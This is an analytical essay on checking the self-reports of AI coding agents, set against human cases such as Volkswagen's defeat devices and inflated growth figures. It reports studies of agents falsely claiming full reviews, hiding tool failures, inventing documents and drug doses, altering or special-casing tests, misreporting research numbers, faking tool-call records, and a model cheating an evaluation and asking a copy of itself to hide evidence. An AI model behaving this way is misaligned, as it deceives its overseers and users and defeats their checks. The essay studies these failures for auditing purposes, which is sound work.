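The statistical method identified which classes to retest, and the retest was convincing because teachers were kept away from the papers. The comparison classes mattered because pupils might have done worse on any retest that didn't count towards their grades. The statistics alone would be weaker evidence against a more careful forger. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same block of answers for several pupils, but a language model could easily invent different mistakes for each one.

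Governments also report on their own performance when they publish growth figures. In a 2022 study, Luis Martínez compared these figures with satellite measurements of night-time light. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported output in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn true growth of 4 per cent into a reported 5.4. The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate.

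Light is only a rough measure of output, since a country can grow by producing things that don't make it brighter. Martínez checked whether many other differences between countries could explain the gap, but his method is better at finding a bias across many countries than at proving that one government lied. The satellites also didn't stop the exaggeration, because the comparison carried no penalty. If lenders based loans on night lights, a government might find it cheaper to install street lamps than to improve its economy.

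### When the product can tell that it is under test

Volkswagen was one of the car makers that fitted defeat devices. Its software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and the length of the drive. The laboratory measured the exhaust correctly, but the car behaved differently outside the test.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Regulators tested them again, still found high emissions, and refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used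 software to cheat on the tests, and said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

The scandal cost the company more than $30 billion, so the penalty was large enough to deter cheating. The laboratory also tested the models before they went on sale, but models with the software were almost certain to pass, so more tests of the same kind would have made no difference. Road measurement worked because the software could not detect it.

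The Gujarat experiment had a similar weakness. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls or run its boiler less on the day. The colleges' visits were unannounced, which made such preparation harder.

### Choosing a check for a coding agent

Evidence that the agent couldn't alter was the main check on false reports in China, in Chicago and in the study of night lights. In the Volkswagen case, that evidence also had to be collected in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. Gujarat relied more on payment and random selection, which gave auditors a reason to collect evidence honestly. The Chinese monitoring contracts show how payment can undo the benefit of a good sensor.

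A company that audits a coding agent needs a similar combination. Suppose the agent gains 100 from a false claim and can lose at most 400. If an auditor reads only logs and test results that the agent could have edited, and misses nine forgeries in ten, checking every report won't deter lying. If the auditor instead runs new tests on a separate copy of the software, and those tests catch nine false claims in ten, the company can deter lying by checking about 28 per cent of reports.

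Checking a random sample of jobs keeps the cost of audits down, but the agent must not be able to tell which jobs the company will check. The auditor, whether a person or another AI model, must have nothing to gain from a favourable result. If the penalty for a false report doesn't affect the agent, audits won't deter it, however often the company runs them.

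## Experiments on AI agents that write their own reports and tests

A company needs to know how often a coding agent's reports are false before it decides how often to audit the agent. Experimenters can measure this because they choose the task, record what the agent does, and know what an honest report would contain.

The cause of a false report is harder to measure. The agent may have made an error, such as copying a number from the wrong file. It may have a habit of reporting success because training rewarded such reports. Or it may have a strategy, choosing the false report because it expected to gain by it. Errors should make the agent's work look worse about as often as better, while habits and strategies mostly make it look better. A strategy should also change with the circumstances, such as whether the agent expects someone to check.

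### Reviews that agents did not finish

When an agent reviews a set of files and reports no problems, the reader can't tell from the report whether the agent opened them all. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. One task was to check mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the tools worked, and each model could fit all the files for a task in its context window. The prompts asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

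Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of opened files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see which defects the agents would report.

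| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58% |

In 80.4 per cent of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed the review was complete or hid the gap. If every agent that opened all the files also claimed a full review, only 366 of the 775 claims of a full review (47 per cent) would be true.

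The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 10 per cent of its incomplete reviews, and in 66 per cent it did not say whether it had covered everything. Claude Opus 5 always addressed coverage, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews. A rule against false statements would therefore catch few of Grok-4.6's misleading reports. A rule requiring every report to list the unopened files would address both false claims and omissions, though an agent could still falsify the list.

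Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. The difference came from the unread evidence, not from the claim itself. Agents reported 83 per cent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and only 2 per cent of the others. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more defects, but their readers knew that someone had to look again. They missed more partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where defects were hard to spot.

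Honest mistakes, such as an agent believing it has opened all 50 files when it has opened 49, can't explain most of the false claims. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Nobody had told the agents to hide anything either, so habit is the most plausible explanation.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could create this habit. Graders who see only the final report may prefer a confident claim to an admission of unfinished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, and so never learned to distinguish finishing from claiming to have finished. In either case, longer tasks should make the problem worse, because reading another hundred files takes more effort but claiming to have read them doesn't. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

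The researchers also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, either requiring or forbidding them to pass parts of the work to subagents, other AI agents that the main agent directs. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the reader, depending on the model. Some of the misleading reviews may be errors by the main agent. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them, which puts the main agent in the same position as the manager.

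These rates come from long, tedious reviews and may not apply to other jobs. The researchers used large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### Tasks that agents could not complete

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks that ordinary faults made impossible to complete honestly, whereas the OverclaimBench agents could have finished their work. To be honest, an agent only had to mention the problem or say where its answer had really come from.

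| What went wrong | How often the agent hid it, on average |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 63% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 54% |
| The agent had no tool to download the file | 72% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 61% |

In the third row, agents took the answer from the similar file without saying so. In the two download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves and presented it as real. They did this in 22 per cent of runs when the download tool was missing and in 45 per cent when the document didn't exist. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint, even inside the invented document, that the content was made up.

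The agents' logs show that simple ignorance doesn't explain every case. One agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This doesn't prove that the agent was following a strategy, because an agent with a strong habit of finishing tasks might do the same. Guo and colleagues point out that a failed tool usually produces only a short error message, which an agent may treat as a minor obstacle.

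GPT-5 never hid the problem when the document didn't exist. It sometimes wrote a substitute but always labelled it as synthetic. It hid the problem in 63 per cent of runs with a broken reading tool and 75 per cent of runs where the file lacked the answer. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 specifically to be less deceptive, and Guo and colleagues think this explains its good results on the download tasks. If so, the training worked in some situations but had much less effect in others that a person would see as similar.

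### Business figures under pressure from targets

In the experiments so far, agents hid their failures without any explicit reward for success. Other researchers have tested agents whose performance depends on a business target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. They placed twelve models in 40 simulated workplaces and wrote two versions of each task. In one version they ordered the agent to meet the target, and in the other they only described the target as a condition of success. Agents could break the rules in several ways, such as manipulating the data behind a report.

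The share of runs with a serious violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. The results for both versions of a task were available in 473 cases:

| | Violation without an order | No violation without an order |
|---|---|---|
| Violation with an order | 109 | 50 |
| No violation with an order | 30 | 284 |

Agents broke the rules in 34 per cent of cases when ordered to meet the target and in 29 per cent when they had only an incentive. A manager therefore can't assume that never telling an agent to cheat will prevent most of the cheating. But every version included the target, so the comparison can't show how many violations the target itself caused.

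Two of the tasks required almost the same analysis. The agent had to check whether experimental data met certain statistical thresholds and then write a report. When the report was for a journal submission, agents committed serious violations in 67 per cent of runs, often by manipulating the data. When it was for renewing a government research grant, they did so in 4.5 per cent of runs. Statistical errors should be about equally common in both tasks, so something about the setting must have changed what the agents were willing to do. However, each figure comes from only about two dozen runs.

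The researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs. Depending on the model, it rated between 61 and 96 per cent of its violations as unethical. The models could usually recognise the problem afterwards, although an agent may find it harder to notice during a task.

Newer models weren't reliably better. The violation rate fell in five of nine comparisons between a model and its predecessor, and rose in the other four. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 6 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 21 per cent with GPT-5.5. All these figures come from deliberately difficult cases, scored without human checks by four AI judges that were also among the models tested.

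### Numbers in research papers

Research agents can run experiments and write papers on the results. Into the Unknown, a 2026 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, had nine agents write follow-up papers to fifteen recent studies in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An AI judge inspected the 135 papers together with the agents' code and files, and only 21 passed its integrity check.

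In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to check whether the agents had invented them. Of the 211 that were results, 53 lacked proper support. Forty-seven of those 53 appeared in the agent's files but described something else. The other six had no source there, though the agent might have calculated them without saving them. The sample overrepresented easily traceable numbers. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

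Some papers reported a standard deviation as if it were an average, or one run's result as the average of several. One agent credited its new method with a score that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. Another reported a ratio of 1.57, a number that appeared in its files only as a running time in seconds. Descriptions of the work were often slightly wrong too. One paper reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, and another reported 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320.

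Many of these look like errors, since an agent gains nothing by confusing a ratio with a running time. But overstating the number of repetitions makes a study look more thorough. Counting how many of the 47 misplaced numbers made the agent's method look better could distinguish errors from self-serving misreporting. If they were errors, about half should have made the method look worse.

A manager who searches the agent's files for each number in its report will miss most unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this test accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of them. They wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results file. It confirmed 85 of the 211 numbers, and people agreed with it on 78 of those. But people could also trace more than half of the numbers that the program couldn't confirm, so an unconfirmed number isn't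 necessarily false.

An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which could have biased the results in its favor, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest when it judged a sample of 30. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of those papers and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, so the ranking seems more trustworthy than the pass rate.

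Agents also report real results selectively. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise, agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their records show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researcher corrected for the selection. This behaviour was closer to a strategy than the misplaced numbers were. Checking each number against its source wouldn't have revealed the problem, because every number was genuine.

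### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents exploit access to their tests. The researchers changed tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, an agent might be told to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but be given a test that passes only if the program classifies 7 as not prime. A correct program fails that test. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions if the two conflicted and not to modify the tests, so any agent whose program passed had broken the rules.

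ImpossibleBench tested eight models on short programming problems and on repairs to large open-source projects, after altering the tests so that a model could not pass them while following its instructions. When one expected answer was changed, GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the short problems but 76 per cent of the repairs. When a test was added that contradicted an existing one, it passed 54 per cent of the repairs, although no program should have been able to satisfy both tests honestly.

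The agents either altered the tests or wrote code that handled the tests as special cases. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory repairs, they altered the tests more than 79 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. More capable models generally cheated more, perhaps because they could find more ways to do so. In the earlier mathematical models, this would mean that skill lowers the falsification cost k. But Anthropic's newer, more capable models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

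An agent can't satisfy two contradictory tests by accident, so programming errors don't explain these results. The agent might still misjudge what the user wants, since tests in real projects are sometimes more up to date than the written instructions. That explanation is weaker for the runs that produced the 54 per cent figure, because the researchers had explicitly told the agent to stop and report a faulty test.

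An agent that often cheats on impossible tasks can still earn most of its passes honestly. Suppose that one task in ten contains a contradictory test, and that an agent honestly passes 80 per cent of the sound tasks and cheats on 54 per cent of the others. Out of 100 tasks, it would have 72 honest passes and 5.4 false ones, so about 7 per cent of its passes would be false. The share would be higher if it also cheated on sound tasks that it found difficult.

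### What instructions and permissions changed

Some experimenters also varied the conditions to see what would make agents more honest. The table shows how often agents cheated or hid a failure before and after each change.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
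| An option to stop and ask for human help, large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| The same option | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| No required answer format | GLM-4.5 | 88% | 53% | Guo and colleagues |
| An instruction not to guess and to report problems | GLM-4.5 | 78% | 30% | Guo and colleagues |

The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain the fault if a test was wrong, rather than shape the code around the test. They almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it only modestly on large projects. A company that tries out its instructions on simple tasks could therefore greatly overestimate how well they will work on its real software.

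The option to stop had a larger effect on large projects. Without it, an agent whose program failed the tests had to keep trying, for up to ten attempts. The option let the agent end the task by asking a person to look at the problem, and it only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. These results suggest that much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 came from having no acceptable way to give up. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, so a company would have to test it on the agent it uses.

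Required answer formats may create the same difficulty. In many of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to reply with one of several options or in a fixed layout, which left little room to say that a file wouldn't open. Removing the requirement reduced concealment by 23 to 40 percentage points in all three models they tested. A company that collects agents' answers in a form could keep the format and add a field for reporting problems.

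Asking only for a download, with no further task that depended on it, helped less. Agents hid the failure somewhat less often, but they were no less likely to invent the document, and two of the three models did so slightly more often.

Limiting access to the tests also reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, the agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also did worse on ordinary ones. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks. This had the largest effect on models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mostly by altering tests, but agents could still write code to fit the tests they had read. A company can combine the two approaches by letting the agent read some tests and hiding others until the final check.

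Small changes had large effects on these agents' behavior, so the agents were probably not following a fixed plan to deceive. The results are consistent with a habit of completing the task by any available means, which weakens when the agent has an honest way to finish. Some agents could still have been cheating strategically, since an agent that wanted a good score would also cheat less if the instructions made cheating less likely to earn one.

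### How cheating on tests can spread

Before language-model agents existed, researchers worried about agents that interfere with their own evaluation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent trained to maximise a reward would gain by interfering with the process that produces it. It distinguishes changing the program that calculates the reward from changing the information that goes into it. In one example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent could change the program so that rocks count as diamonds, or trick the sensor that reports what is in the area.

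Everitt and colleagues excluded gaming, their term for an agent exploiting a badly designed reward without interfering with it. Gaming is a multitask problem, and deceiving the sensor is a form of falsification. They derived designs that give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it becomes. At the time, they thought most agents could not tamper seriously.

Agents have since tried to deceive evaluators by faking records of their actions. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. Some agents expected the scorer to inspect the record of their actions, and faking it for that reason looks much more like a strategy than a habit.

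Training that rewards cheating on tests may also make a model less honest in other work. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on the tests for its programs during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

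In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that a model that learned reward hacking in Anthropic's own coding tasks went on to misbehave in many other ways, according to Smyth and colleagues. Standard safety training removed this misbehaviour in tests resembling ordinary chats, but not when the model worked as an agent.

Developers have tried to prevent the spread with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that task. The aim is to give the model no reason to learn that it is dishonest in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used it in training its own models.

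Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the problem or only hide it. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice. When they trained GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of general questions. The rate was 22.3 per cent when they asked the same questions but told it to put its answer in a code template.

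Further training on good examples worked better. After training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers with the code template only 0.41 per cent of the time, though this was still about ten times its rate without the template.

Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. Anthropic's reinforcement learning is probably closer to the first case, since the model learns from its own attempts.

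Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments with deliberately bad training data, mostly insecure code rather than examples of cheating on tests, so the rates they found don't carry over to commercial coding agents. But a company that checks a model's honesty by asking it questions in a chat could miss dishonesty that appears only when the model works with code. The company should test the agent in the same software and with the same instructions that its staff will use.

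## What deployed AI agents report about their own work

Developers who use coding agents in their daily work leave records of what they asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. Researchers can study these records without inventing tasks or tempting an agent to cheat. But the work has no planted defects to check the reports against, so researchers have to decide what counts as a false report. Three studies from 2026 used different definitions and found very different rates of false reports.

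### False reports that developers challenged

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used an AI model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, then a second pass to remove those that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. In 22.58 per cent of them, the agent had misreported the state of its work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent might report that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message would show that it hadn't.

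About 3,640 of the developers' objections (22.58 per cent) concerned misreports, but this is not the share of the agents' reports that were false. Developers do not object to false reports they believe, so counting objections misses the reports most likely to mislead a principal. It also misses those that a developer noticed and fixed without objecting.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message they sent, but misreports made up a growing share of the objections. Misreports per message may still have fallen. If objections per message halved and the share of misreports rose from 20 to 25 per cent, for example, misreports per message would fall by more than a third. Command-line agents also became more common in the later months, and misreports made up 27 per cent of objections to them, compared with 20 per cent for agents built into code editors. Within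 each group, the share rose too little to be statistically significant.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident claims of completion more than honest reporting. Smyth and colleagues offer a similar explanation for false claims of full reviews. The session logs can't confirm this explanation, and they show no cause for nearly half of the misreports.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. In 10.3 per cent of these, the agent had reported actions it never took. One user described an agent whose owners measured how quickly it resolved customers' support tickets. The agent improved its score by marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

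Reddit posts are a poor guide to how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. Their answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

### Reports checked against the agent's records

To find false reports that nobody challenged, researchers have to check reports whether or not anyone complained. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and kept the 435 within their study's scope. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the records of the agent's actions, and another verified the results. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records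 could establish.

They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent. Individual claims were more reliable. The scores that Yang and colleagues publish for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to test it were unfaithful. Most of those came from 57 reports that each contained three or more unfaithful claims.

Some of the unfaithful claims may have been true, since an agent that reports a working repair without enough evidence could still have repaired the fault. But Yang and colleagues probably missed some false claims, because they counted a claim as a problem only if the surviving records could settle the matter.

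The researchers also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing substantial real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", although the health check had examined the old version.

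The tests and the health check were genuine, and both would have appeared in an execution log. A manager who asked only whether the tests had passed would have accepted the first report. She would have had to look at the pull request to catch the error.

The high share of overstatements does not rule out simple mistakes. Users have little reason to challenge a report that makes the work look worse than it is, so a sample of challenged claims would contain mostly overstatements even if agents erred equally in both directions.

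### What a final report leaves out

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the agent's final message with its execution log in 5,115 sessions. On average, the message mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

Much of this gap comes from the length of the reports and the way the researchers counted. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so an agent that truthfully reported editing twelve files in one sentence would get credit for one edit. Four claims could therefore cover at most 7 per cent of the actions, even if all of them were true, and a manager would not want a report long enough to cover every action.

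More worryingly, the amount a report left out was almost no help in identifying work that had problems. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions. A manager therefore can't decide which jobs to inspect by looking for unusually sparse reports.

Agents dropped an average of 28 per cent of the steps they had planned. Their final reports also tended to follow the original plan instead of what they had done, and more so the further their actions departed from the plan.

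This comparison is crude because it reduces the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six broad types of action, such as reading or editing. The same pattern would appear if the researchers' software miscategorized some logged actions, because the log would then look unlike both the plan and the report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but the AI model they used as a judge agreed poorly with a human reader, so they drew no conclusion from the count. The human reader did find some clear examples, including an agent that reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

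### Why these rates can't be compared

The percentages answer different questions:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Misreports that the developer objected to | All problems that developers objected to | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one contradicted or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the final report mentioned | All actions in the session | 9.4% |
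| Mittal and colleagues | Accounts of agents reporting actions they never took | Failures that users described on Reddit | 10.3% |

The first two measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 sessions each end with a report, and 40 of the reports contain an unsupported claim. Developers challenge 10 of those claims and object to 35 other problems. Yang and colleagues' method would give 40 of 100 reports, or 40 per cent, while Tang and colleagues' would give 10 of 45 objections, or 22 per cent. If the agents then wrote better code and the other objections fell to 10, the second figure would rise to 50 per cent even though the reports had not changed.

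All three studies of coding sessions use SWE-chat, a public collection from developers who agreed to have their sessions logged. It supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions and all the sessions in the other two studies. Yang and colleagues found their 339 challenged claims by starting from Tang and colleagues' list of misreports. The three studies therefore can't confirm one another's findings the way independent samples could.

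SWE-chat is also an unusual sample. The developers in it adopted coding agents early and work on public projects, and 83 per cent of the sessions come from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Yang and colleagues caution that the 37.24 per cent figure applies to the reports they sampled and isn't an estimate for the whole collection. A company with private code, other agents and stricter rules for releasing software could see a much higher or lower rate.

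### Wasted effort and lasting damage

Tang and colleagues examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to a problem, including episodes that had nothing to do with false reports. In 90.5 per cent, the problem only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved agents exceeding their permissions, for example by deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. Those 11 episodes are therefore weak evidence about the harm from false reports.

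Yang and colleagues measured how much time and how many messages it took to deal with a false or unsupported claim after a user challenged it. It typically took three messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time, though a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. The actual time lost could be higher, because these figures leave out the minutes the user spent reading and thinking between messages. It could also be lower, because they include time the agent spent finishing work that the user needed anyway and that the agent had already claimed to have done.

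Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages about these problems, compared with 18 per cent of messages in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had reported.

All of these harms come from problems that somebody caught. A developer who believes a false report may build on it for months, and the session log won't record the eventual loss. Tang and colleagues warn that the damage stayed small partly because developers were watching. In the few episodes where the log showed a resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 3 per cent of the time. Outside systems accounted for 7.8 per cent of damage cases among command-line agents, which often work with less supervision, compared with 1.6 per cent among agents in code editors.

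In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, users thought the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to notice. They were judging written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. But if they are right, records of noticed failures make agents look safer than they are.

### What AI companies disclose

AI companies have records that outsiders lack, and they publish some results in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI had its new model GPT-5.6 Sol respond to real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25 per cent of the tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

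The system card's rate of seriously unwanted actions was low, but by definition it excluded less serious problems. A wrong count or a premature "Done" might not be serious enough to qualify, but either could put a report among Yang and colleagues' 37 per cent. The rate also combines invented results with other misconduct, so it isn't a rate of false completion claims. A company that gave the model 10,000 similar tasks a month could expect about 25 seriously unwanted actions, and it would still need a separate check on ordinary reports.

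Companies also choose which incidents to reveal. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for years. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

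Before that promise, outsiders couldn't tell whether a quiet month meant that nothing had gone wrong or that OpenAI was withholding bad news. In Dye's model, investors face the same uncertainty about a silent manager. A regular schedule makes a missing report noticeable, but the company still decides which incidents to include. The German wiki was unusual because the agents left traces that outsiders could find.

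### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

An outside evaluator can check a company's claims, but the model being tested may interfere. This happened when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its early submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

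METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored the detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice matters so much because cheating affected several of the longest and most informative tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the evaluator discards those five attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, but within it under the other two.

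The usual rule can also be wrong, because it underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly and overestimates one whose cheating the evaluator sometimes misses. METR didn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

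OpenAI also had to approve METR's published account, because the evaluation used confidential information. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat after the reform, METR needed access and permission to publish from the company it was evaluating.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. According to OpenAI, models under test communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

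### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Companies sometimes ask an AI model to produce a performance measure. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model, Claude, carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached level 3 or higher by August, but none had reached level 5.

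*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic made the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels.

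The index is therefore an authored signal, although nobody has shown that it is wrong. Using separate copies as raters prevents the copy that studied a task from also grading it, but the raters share Claude's training and may share its blind spots. If Claude tends to overestimate its contribution to joint projects, ten more copies would probably do the same. The raters also depend on workplace records. If agents wrote some of those records, they could already overstate an agent's contribution when the raters read them.

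Even slightly generous raters could change the result, because so much of the work had already reached level 3 that many tasks may lie close to the boundary with level 4. For the same reason, a modest change in how people work with Claude could cause a large rise in the index. If the raters applied the same standard to both months, the rise since February is still stronger evidence than the exact figure of 26 per cent, because a steady bias can't by itself produce growth from almost nothing to a quarter.

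Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would prefer the figure to be too high or too low. A high number might impress investors, and it supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. A lower number might attract less attention from regulators. Readers therefore can't correct for any bias, just as investors can't correct for a manager's bias when they don't know the manager's objective.

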